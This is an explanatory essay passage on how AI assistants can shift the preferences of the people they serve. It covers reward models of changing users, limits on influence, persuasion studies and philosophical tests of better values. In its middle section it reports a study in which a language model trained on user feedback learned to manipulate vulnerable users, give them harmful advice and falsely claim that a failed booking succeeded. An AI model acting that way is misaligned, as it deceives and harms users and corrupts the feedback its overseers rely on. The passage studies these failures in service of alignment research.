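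To update an agent's goals as people change, developers depend on what people tell them, which their models may already have influenced. Many of the people who comment on the next version of Claude's constitution will have spent months talking to models trained on the last one. Claude models also contributed to the constitution and so helped shape their successors' values, much as in Armstrong's series of agents, although people made the final decisions.

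## Which changes should an agent follow if it can cause them?

If an agent has helped shape what people want, following their latest wishes may mean following the results of its own influence. Suppose Ana's assistant learns that she is more pleased when it soothes her worries about her blood pressure than when it encourages her to eat well. A few months later she is happily eating crisps and gives the assistant top ratings, although this outcome would have horrified her when she installed it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) begin *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a similar case and ask whether we should call such an assistant aligned.

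An agent should follow *legitimate changes*, not those produced by manipulation or pressure. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that telling them apart requires understanding how a change came about. If Ana's answers to moral questions change because she has thought harder about the information in front of her, an agent should probably follow the new answers, but if she has just stopped reading the questions properly, it should probably keep to the old ones. This test is harder to apply when the agent itself helped cause the change.

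### A model in which the person can change

An ordinary decision model has one reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores the action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward decision process* adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything about them that affects how they judge the agent, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the agent's actions can change θ as well as s.

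In this model, one event can have several scores. Ana might give a delivery of crisps −5 if she worries about her blood pressure and +5 if she has stopped worrying. Each version of Ana can also score deliveries made to the other. The worried Ana may say that she doesn't want crisps even if she later stops worrying.

A policy is best for a particular θ if it earns the highest total of R_θ over the whole period, whatever state the person is in along the way. If one policy is best for every θ the person could reach, the agent should clearly follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the case *normatively ambiguous*. Designers then have to decide whose scores to use at each step. The mathematics doesn't determine that choice, even if designers know every state a person could reach and exactly how each action would change the person.

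### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state.

| Action | Score from Bob in his natural state | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants to see this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see it, so no policy is best under both sets of preferences.

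Suppose the system's reward is Bob's satisfaction at each moment, as in many recommendation systems that learn from clicks. Showing him the content at each of H steps earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more (20 versus 0). Over three steps, converting Bob earns more (100 versus 30), so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him.

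Saying that the system has done Bob a favour because he is more satisfied as a conspiracy theorist assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the converted Bob. If the original Bob knew how the system added up his scores, he could change his −100 to −10,000 to prevent the conversion. The converted Bob could then raise his own score in response, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and think it would not be easy to prevent.

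Using Bob's initial preferences instead protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content and to pull him back if he begins to doubt it. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him in this state, he will ask to stay in it. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, a one-person version of the lock-in that could affect whole societies.

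The payoffs alone don't justify trusting Bob's natural state over the other one, though most people probably would. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second story that has the same payoffs. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

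Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the other system to convert Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. To tell them apart, a rule needs other information, such as whether the content is true.

### The poet who got what he wanted

Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead them to stop holding those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it and rate each step of that life at −10.

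An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences will get him to write poetry and then keep him at it, however much he comes to hate it. It will also change what he wants, even though it may seem to have no reason to, because living the life he initially wanted gives him new preferences.

Some people would defend the assistant because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and thought it was worth doing anyway. That is a reasonable defence of helping him start, but a much weaker one of encouraging him endlessly once he has tried poetry and wants to stop.

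Carroll and colleagues judge whether an agent has influenced someone by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An objective has an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have under inaction. The agent doesn't have to intend the change, so Derek's case counts. Keeping people as they are can count too, as with the converted Bob, who would have returned to his natural state if the system had left him alone.

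### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts. The table shows how each would affect Bob if he starts in his natural state, and Derek if he starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | It can pay to make people easier to please |
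| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | It can lock in a bad start or make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that path |
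| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | It rules out teaching and therapy, and often everything but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | The agent is less capable and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person that designers consider right | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
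| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often only inaction is allowed |

Several existing training methods roughly resemble one of these objectives. Learning from human feedback is close to final reward when people judge an answer after reading it. The answer may change their judgement, so a model can gain by flattering them or sounding authoritative. Training a reward model once and then optimising for it over long conversations is closer to initial reward. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that its user approved of at the start.

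These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the payoffs themselves. The examples prove that each objective can fail, either by causing influence most people would reject or by forbidding nearly everything, but they don't show how often this would happen with real people.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, so one remedy might be to limit how far ahead agents plan. A short *horizon*, the number of steps an agent takes into account, also rules out any influence that takes longer than that. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon can encourage influence in simple cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, influencing them becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

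But a system with a short horizon doesn't account for the later harm its influence causes. A misleading headline gets a click but makes readers trust the site less afterward. A recommendation system that considers only the next click will always choose that headline. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. They add that a longer horizon could let a system discover how to make people addicted, which it could never learn by looking only one click ahead.

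There may not be a safe length in between. Suppose the supermarket's assistant can leave Ana's tastes alone and earn 1 point a day, or push a new range of snacks. Pushing annoys her, and the assistant loses 10 points on each of the first two days. It then earns 9 points on the third day, 8 on the fourth, and one point less each day after that. The payoffs come from an example in Carroll and colleagues' appendix, where the agent has to stick with its first choice.

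If the assistant plans five days ahead, leaving her alone scores 5 points and pushing her scores 4. At six days, pushing wins by 10 to 6, and it is still ahead at fifteen days, by 19 to 15. At sixteen days, leaving her alone wins again, by 16 to 15. Engineers who tested only horizons of five and sixteen days would find no incentive to influence her, and might wrongly conclude that ten days was safe.

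### When every possible self has a veto

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to avoid choosing between versions of a person. It first requires that every version the person could become rates the agent's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to another could improve things for one version only by making them worse for another.

This rule would let Ana's assistant teach her to cook a light dinner for six, if both the Ana who counts calories and the Ana who lives for company would be glad of it. Bob in his natural state rates each showing of conspiracy content 110 points below inaction, so that version of him vetoes all of it. Because Diana's payoffs are the same, the rule can't protect Bob without also forbidding her trainer from ever nudging her, which makes the trainer useless.

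The more ways a person could change, the more possible versions of that person can veto an action, including very unlikely ones. "Doing nothing" also needs a definition, because a news site, for example, has to put something at the top of the page. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat a ranking based on readers' votes as inaction, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If every useful action is vetoed, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

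### Can a model learn to manipulate people?

An influence incentive does harm only if a model learns to exploit it during training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would happen with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on the best and worst conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process.

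The model behaved well in nearly all cases at first, but picked up harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It told a chef who was recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. When a restaurant's booking system failed and the user couldn't see the failure, it claimed to have booked a table. It suggested to a transplant patient that missing one dose of a vital medicine wouldn't matter much. When asked about politics, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

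The transplant patient's case is most like Bob's. Simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the model gained by changing what they decided to do. In the other cases, it mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had, without changing what they valued.

Real users wouldn't all reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2 per cent of the users seeking therapy rewarded it, and the model could see notes about each user's character. The model learned to give harmful advice to that 2 per cent and to treat the others properly. One user, Mateo, wrote that he had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his wife needed to be more submissive.

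The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking at all. For example, it warned a user who wanted a film festival pass that reading so many subtitles could be tiring.

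The simulated users had instructions that made them easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't establish how often commercial assistants behave like this. It does show that training can produce a manipulative model even if nobody wants one. This would only require a few real users to reward bad advice, and some probably do.

### How far do assistants shift people's views?

The results of persuasion experiments on real people vary widely with the setting. The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations. The models moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts did (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports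 that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

People may be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to a machine. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

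The effect looks much smaller in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, whose AI assistant covertly argued for a position on universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it an opportunity. After eight weeks, their views had moved by about 1 percentage point. In a separate survey experiment, a single open conversation on the same subject had an effect of about 21 points. Tadepalli similarly finds no sign that AI persuasion is having a large effect outside experiments.

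These studies mostly measured opinions on policy, which can change while a person's values stay the same. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations shifted people's moral judgements in the direction the researchers had chosen, and that the shift was still there two weeks later. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result was only just statistically significant, so the study needs repeating.

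Ana's assistant rarely argues with her about food, but it decides which dinners she sees, a kind of influence that none of these experiments tested. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing their feeds, without trying to persuade them, shifted the emotions they expressed. The results on covert persuasion are therefore reassuring about politics, but they don't show how someone's tastes change after an assistant has chosen their menus for two years.

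*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to Bob's case. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory. People whose model promoted the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people whose model argued against it did, and they came away with more trust in AI. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding it for promoting conspiracy theories.

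The study also points to a partial remedy. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the effect. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

### Influence that people want

We shouldn't want agents to avoid all influence, since the models that argued against conspiracy theories in the same experiment were changing minds too. A language tutor that didn't change its pupils would be useless, and people go to therapy because they want to change. *Constructive Alignment* points out that societies shape preferences on purpose all the time. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

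How an agent influences someone matters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Ana's assistant would persuade her by explaining how much salt was in her soup, and manipulate her by pretending that the fresh fish had sold out. The distinction is less helpful with the menus, because an assistant that never mentions fish neither gives her reasons nor lies to her.

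Consent also matters, but it isn't obvious when the person has to give it. Bob approves of his conversion only afterwards, and Derek approves of becoming a poet only beforehand. We could require approval at both times, which would rule out both cases and still permit most teaching. It would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana while she is tired, unless she had agreed to it on a better day. Even if she had agreed, she might be refusing today because she is ill.

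A good human trainer would notice the difference. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People usually help one another acceptably as they change, without any theory of whose preferences should count, so it may be possible to build assistants that do the same.

### Setting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes governing an agent's influence instead of trying to eliminate it. The agent would try to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, using only policies that stay within five limits.

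| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The agent doesn't create much lasting conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back at the end, doesn't strongly prefer another course that was available |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been |
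| Epistemic integrity | Factual mistakes that affect the person's preferences don't grow, on average |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the agent is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

The framework needs both limits. Reflective endorsement would let the system convert Bob, because he approves of the result, but epistemic integrity would prevent this if the conspiracy theories are false. Derek has no false beliefs about poetry, so epistemic integrity wouldn't protect him, but reflective endorsement would, because he ends up regretting the change. The framework can also treat Bob and Diana differently despite their identical payoffs, because it represents beliefs separately from preferences.

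Bounded influence has the most detailed formula. It compares the person's expected preferences under the agent with those under a *baseline*, such as having no agent or, for an AI tutor, having a human one:

gap at step t = distance between expected preferences with the agent and under the baseline

No single gap may exceed a maximum δ, and the gaps added together may not exceed a budget B.

Suppose Ana's liking for cooking would stay at 4 out of 10 without her assistant, but with it rises to 5 in the first month and 6 in the second, then stays there. The monthly gaps are 1, 2, 2 and 2. If δ, the cap on each gap, is 2 and B, the budget for their total, is 6, the assistant stays within both limits for three months. In the fourth month the total reaches 7 and exceeds the budget, although Ana has stopped changing and is glad that she learned to cook. Any lasting change will eventually use up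 the budget, and the formula would count an equal rise in a taste for gambling the same way. In the paper, δ is meant to limit the speed of change, but an assistant could still cause the largest allowed gap in one day. Designers could fix some of this by counting new changes instead of gaps.

### Who would measure it, and who would decide?

Nobody can observe what Ana would have wanted without her assistant. A company could estimate the assistant's average influence by giving randomly chosen customers a neutral version, much as the covert persuasion experiment detected a tiny average shift among 3,160 people. But averages can hide the harm that Williams and colleagues found. If an assistant moved 2 per cent of its users by 20 points and left the rest alone, the average would move by only 0.4 points, less than half the shift in that experiment.

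How people are asked about their preferences can also change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* notes that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Factual mistakes are easier to measure than most other quantities, at least where good evidence exists. But an assistant could influence Ana a great deal by choosing which true things to tell her.

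Even perfect measurements wouldn't determine the limits. *Constructive Alignment* leaves open the budget, the baseline and how to measure distance, and says that each choice reflects moral commitments as well as facts. For example, it acknowledges that using no intervention as the baseline works badly for someone with an addiction, because leaving that person alone may preserve the harm. It also suggests stricter requirements as a system's influence grows, but it doesn't say who should set them.

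The supermarket is a poor candidate, since it could choose its own shop, full of adverts for crisps, as the baseline. A regulator could require a fairer comparison and publish the results, but it would have to set the same budget for people who want very different amounts of help. Ana could set her own limits and ask the assistant to push her towards cooking but never towards snacks. That seems the best choice where the decision affects only her, although the limits she sets now could restrict her a year later, when she wants to change them.

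A budget also limits how much an agent may change someone, but not the direction of the change. A tutor who helps a pupil overcome a prejudice might use as much of the budget as a recruiter who teaches the pupil to hate.

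## What separates better values from merely different ones?

To tell growth from corruption, an agent needs a test of whether a person's new values are better than the old ones. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several, and two cases help compare them.

In the first case, a society that used to accept slavery comes to reject it. Nearly everyone now thinks this was an improvement, so a good test should classify it as one and classify the reverse as a change for the worse. The second case is less clear. Years ago Ana wanted to open a restaurant, and now she doesn't. Her present preference would be the same under either of two explanations. She may have realised that she really wanted to feed people she likes, which she now does at home, or her assistant may have kept showing her stories about bankrupt restaurants until she stopped thinking about it.

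### What we would want if we knew more

One answer is that better values are the ones we would have if we knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person he wishes he were. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, the last condition keeps the murder out of his extrapolated volition.

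*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this to all of humanity. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they had also "grown up farther together", and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wants it to be cautious when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, contradict one another, or would make no sense to the person today. These problems should weaken a recommendation to act much more than they weaken a warning against acting.

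Yudkowsky says slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and he wants the extrapolation to go far enough to show which of our own practices are like that. Many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about enslaved people, so learning more would have removed part of their case. For Ana, the test is whether she would want the restaurant again if she knew what running one was like and how her assistant had chosen its stories.

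People may still disagree after all this learning. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says the AI should leave such matters alone. If everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the former and let people choose their own toppings. The proposal also takes into account how strong and clear a preference is, not only how many people hold it. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

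Giving weight to how strongly people care wouldn't protect enslaved people if their owners also cared strongly. Arbital considers a world in which 90 per cent of people, however well informed, would want to own artificial people as slaves, and would gain enough from it to outweigh everyone else. It proposes a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. After a veto, the AI would repeat the extrapolation, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare given unchecked power. If that result were also vetoed, the AI would shut down. This might well prevent slavery, but only because the designers had already decided that people who don't care about others shouldn't have a say.

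The basic conditions involve moral choices too, and Arbital accepts that even "know more" seems to be a value-laden term. The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us should correct those desires at all. We put a new battery in a slow watch because it shows the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, it couldn't be wrong, and we would have no reason to fix it.

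Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who wants to know which ice cream they like best might clean their palate between flavours, and they can see the point of this without knowing which flavour they will prefer. This is a good reason to tell Ana what running a restaurant is like. But Sobel's argument here is about what is good for the person choosing, so it gives a slaveholder who fully understands slavery and still profits from it no reason to stop.

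*On the limits of idealized values* raises three further problems. Ana needs values to choose which ideal version of herself to trust (circularity), and different versions may give different answers (indeterminacy). She could also spend years trying to discover what her ideal self would want when she has to make up her own mind (passivity).

### Bringing principles and judgements into line

Another test starts from what people already believe. The philosopher John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state people reach by revising their general principles, their judgements about particular cases, or both, until the two fit together. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim for a friendly AI as combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species.

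A citizen of the slave society might believe that nobody should suffer for another person's profit, and also that it is acceptable for his neighbour to own slaves. He can't consistently hold both beliefs. He could give up the second, but he could also narrow the first to protect only people like himself, which would make his views consistent but still terrible.

Defenders of the method usually reply that he hasn't reflected widely enough, and should also consider the relevant facts, rival moral theories and the objections of other people, including those his neighbour has enslaved. If he narrowed his principle because he thought enslaved people suffered less, the facts would count against him. Wider reflection makes a bad equilibrium harder to reach but not impossible, since someone who cares only about himself can know all the facts and hold consistent beliefs. Defenders can fairly add that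 no other method guarantees good values either, and that we would have to use our moral judgement to recognise one that did.

Ana's old ambition conflicted with her desire for free evenings and time with her friends. To be consistent, she had to give something up, but consistency didn't determine what. She could have kept the restaurant and seen less of her friends.

### Giving past and future selves a say

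Both methods discussed so far try to find a single best set of values for a person. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead proposes, in Tomašev and colleagues' summary, that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of our past, present and expected future selves.

Suppose Ana inherits enough money to open the restaurant after all. Each self scores the two options from 0 to 10. The future score for each option comes from the Ana she would become if she chose it.

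| Option | Past Ana | Present Ana | Future Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the restaurant | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Don't open it | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If past Ana has a weight of w and the other two share the rest equally, opening the restaurant scores 10w + 3(1 − w) and not opening it scores 5.5(1 − w). The totals are equal when w is 0.2. When w is 0.1, not opening scores higher, at 4.95 to 3.7. When w is 0.3, opening scores higher, at 5.1 to 3.85.

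So the answer depends on weights that the scores don't supply. A defender could say that past Ana should count for more if present Ana still understands and respects her reasons. That is sensible, but the table would be the same whether Ana had outgrown her ambition or her assistant had worn it down. Treating these cases differently would require giving less weight to a self that manipulation had produced, and using another test to identify that self.

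The method is also a poor guide to the slavery case. A society that has just abolished slavery has a past self that approved of slavery, and any weight given to that self counts in favor of bringing it back. Pettigrew's proposal concerns a person's choices about their own life, so this isn't a fault in it, but an agent couldn't use it to judge how a whole society had changed.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they both teach us something we couldn't have known without having them and change what we care about. If running a restaurant is like this, Ana can't work out her future score of 4 in advance. Tomašev and colleagues add that an assistant that ties people to their current values may keep them from having such experiences.

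Ana could ask a hundred restaurant owners how they feel about their choice. She would learn how such a life usually turns out, though she might be unusual. She could also work in a friend's kitchen for a month. Neither would settle the matter, but either would inform her better than a guess would.

Slaveholders couldn't know from experience what it was like to be enslaved either, but the people they enslaved did know, and some of them described it.

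### Improving one value at a time

The fourth approach doesn't require an ideal self or a complete set of consistent beliefs. It compares an old value with a new one and asks whether the change from one to the other was an improvement. Edelman and colleagues describe two ways in which it can be:

- The new value corrects an error or omission in the old one.
- The new value reconciles two older ones that conflict. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person they are talking to, which helps them see when each should come first.

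They apply this reasoning to slavery. A record of preferences would show only that a society once accepted slavery and later rejected it. A record that included people's reasons could show that the society had come to rely on a more general principle, the dignity of every person. This principle corrected an omission, because the society's earlier concern for dignity had left out enslaved people.

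This test separates the two ways Ana's ambition might have changed. If she realised that she had wanted to feed people she likes, she understands her old ambition better and can pursue what mattered in it without the restaurant. If her assistant wore her down, nothing in her new outlook explains what was wrong with the old one.

However, people who have been manipulated often believe they have learned something. After coming to believe conspiracy theories, Bob would say that he had been wrong to trust the news. Someone who wanted to restore slavery could likewise claim that abolitionists had overlooked the economy. The best reply is that other people can examine the reasons given for such claims. Bob's friends can check whether the conspiracy exists, and former slaves can explain why a richer economy wouldn't make up for slavery. A change for the worse is then much less likely to pass the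 test, provided that the people who examine the reasons are free to disagree and include those the change would harm.

### Asking 500 people which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) turned this approach into a procedure called *Moral Graph Elicitation*. They tried it with a sample of 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation.

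Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. The second came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. When people gave slogans, it asked what they had paid attention to when they made similar choices. For example, someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up describing chances for the girl to talk to mentors with more experience of life. The chatbot wrote the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97 per cent of participants completed one.

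To compare the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about someone who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers counted a new value as wiser if it clarified what was important in the old one or balanced it with other concerns, so that someone who learned it no longer needed the old one. If a majority judged the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. In one case, participants thought it wiser to help people put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

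The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the first judgement also raises C's score, even though nobody compared C with A. Counting votes for each value separately would ignore that indirect support.

The PageRank results also reflected participants' experience to some extent. In 60 of the interviews, participants said that they had had an abortion or considered one. They most often described the value "informed autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent of these interviews. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank results, but it slipped slightly when they only counted votes. It rose even though nobody had told the system whose experience was relevant. This is encouraging,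 but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. On every relevant survey question, the procedure scored higher than an older method did in two trials. In the older method, people vote on one another's statements online.

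These results show that people liked the procedure, but not that the winning values were better. The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop in which participants judged each value wiser than the one before it. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the graph's 100 arrows cover fewer than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, which left few opportunities for a cycle to form. Participants were about as likely to approve of a value from another question (38.3 per cent) as one from their own (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that people approve of almost any kind-sounding value.

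The stories are a bigger weakness because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally convincing stories in both directions and seeing whether people still favoured the same value. The interviews may also influence people. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), using language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards more personal concerns.

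If researchers had run this procedure only among the free citizens of a slave society, most participants might have judged that a slaveholder who stopped feeling guilty had become wiser. Including enslaved people would have added those with the most relevant experience, but a majority would still have decided each comparison.

There is little evidence so far about how a model trained on such values would behave. The Meaning Alignment Institute later released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model that marks which considerations influenced each part of its answers. It was trained on artificial conversations, not on the 500 interviews, and its documentation gives no test results. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether the procedure could work for larger and more diverse populations.

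### What an agent could use now

No existing agent can work out what humanity would want if it knew everything relevant. Arbital itself recommends against giving this goal to the first very advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right on a first attempt. But each approach suggests something today's language models could do on a small scale.

| Approach | What Ana's assistant could do now | What remains an ideal |
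|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating wishes | Correct a factual mistake, then ask her again | Predicting what she would want if she knew everything |
| Reflective equilibrium | Point out that two of her aims conflict | Making all her beliefs fit together |
| Past and future selves | Remind her why she once wanted the restaurant, and find people who have opened one | Giving every self an accurate score and weight |
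| Step-by-step improvement | Ask what her new view explains that the old one missed | Proving that nobody manipulated her answer |

The last approach is the most practical because it needs only two values and a reason for preferring one of them. Ana can give that reason in her own words, and other people can examine it.

Yudkowsky recommends that people not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at predicting such things and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. The same limit would also suit an assistant. It could tell Ana that the bankruptcy stories were unrepresentative, but it couldn't start looking for business premises just because it had decided that a wiser Ana would want them.

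The rule works less well when the assistant has caused the change, since Ana may agree with whatever it has taught her to think. It would then be better for someone else to ask the questions, such as a friend who remembers why she wanted the restaurant, or a program the supermarket doesn't own. If Ana can't say why she gave up the idea, that is a good reason to raise it with her again, but not to decide for her.
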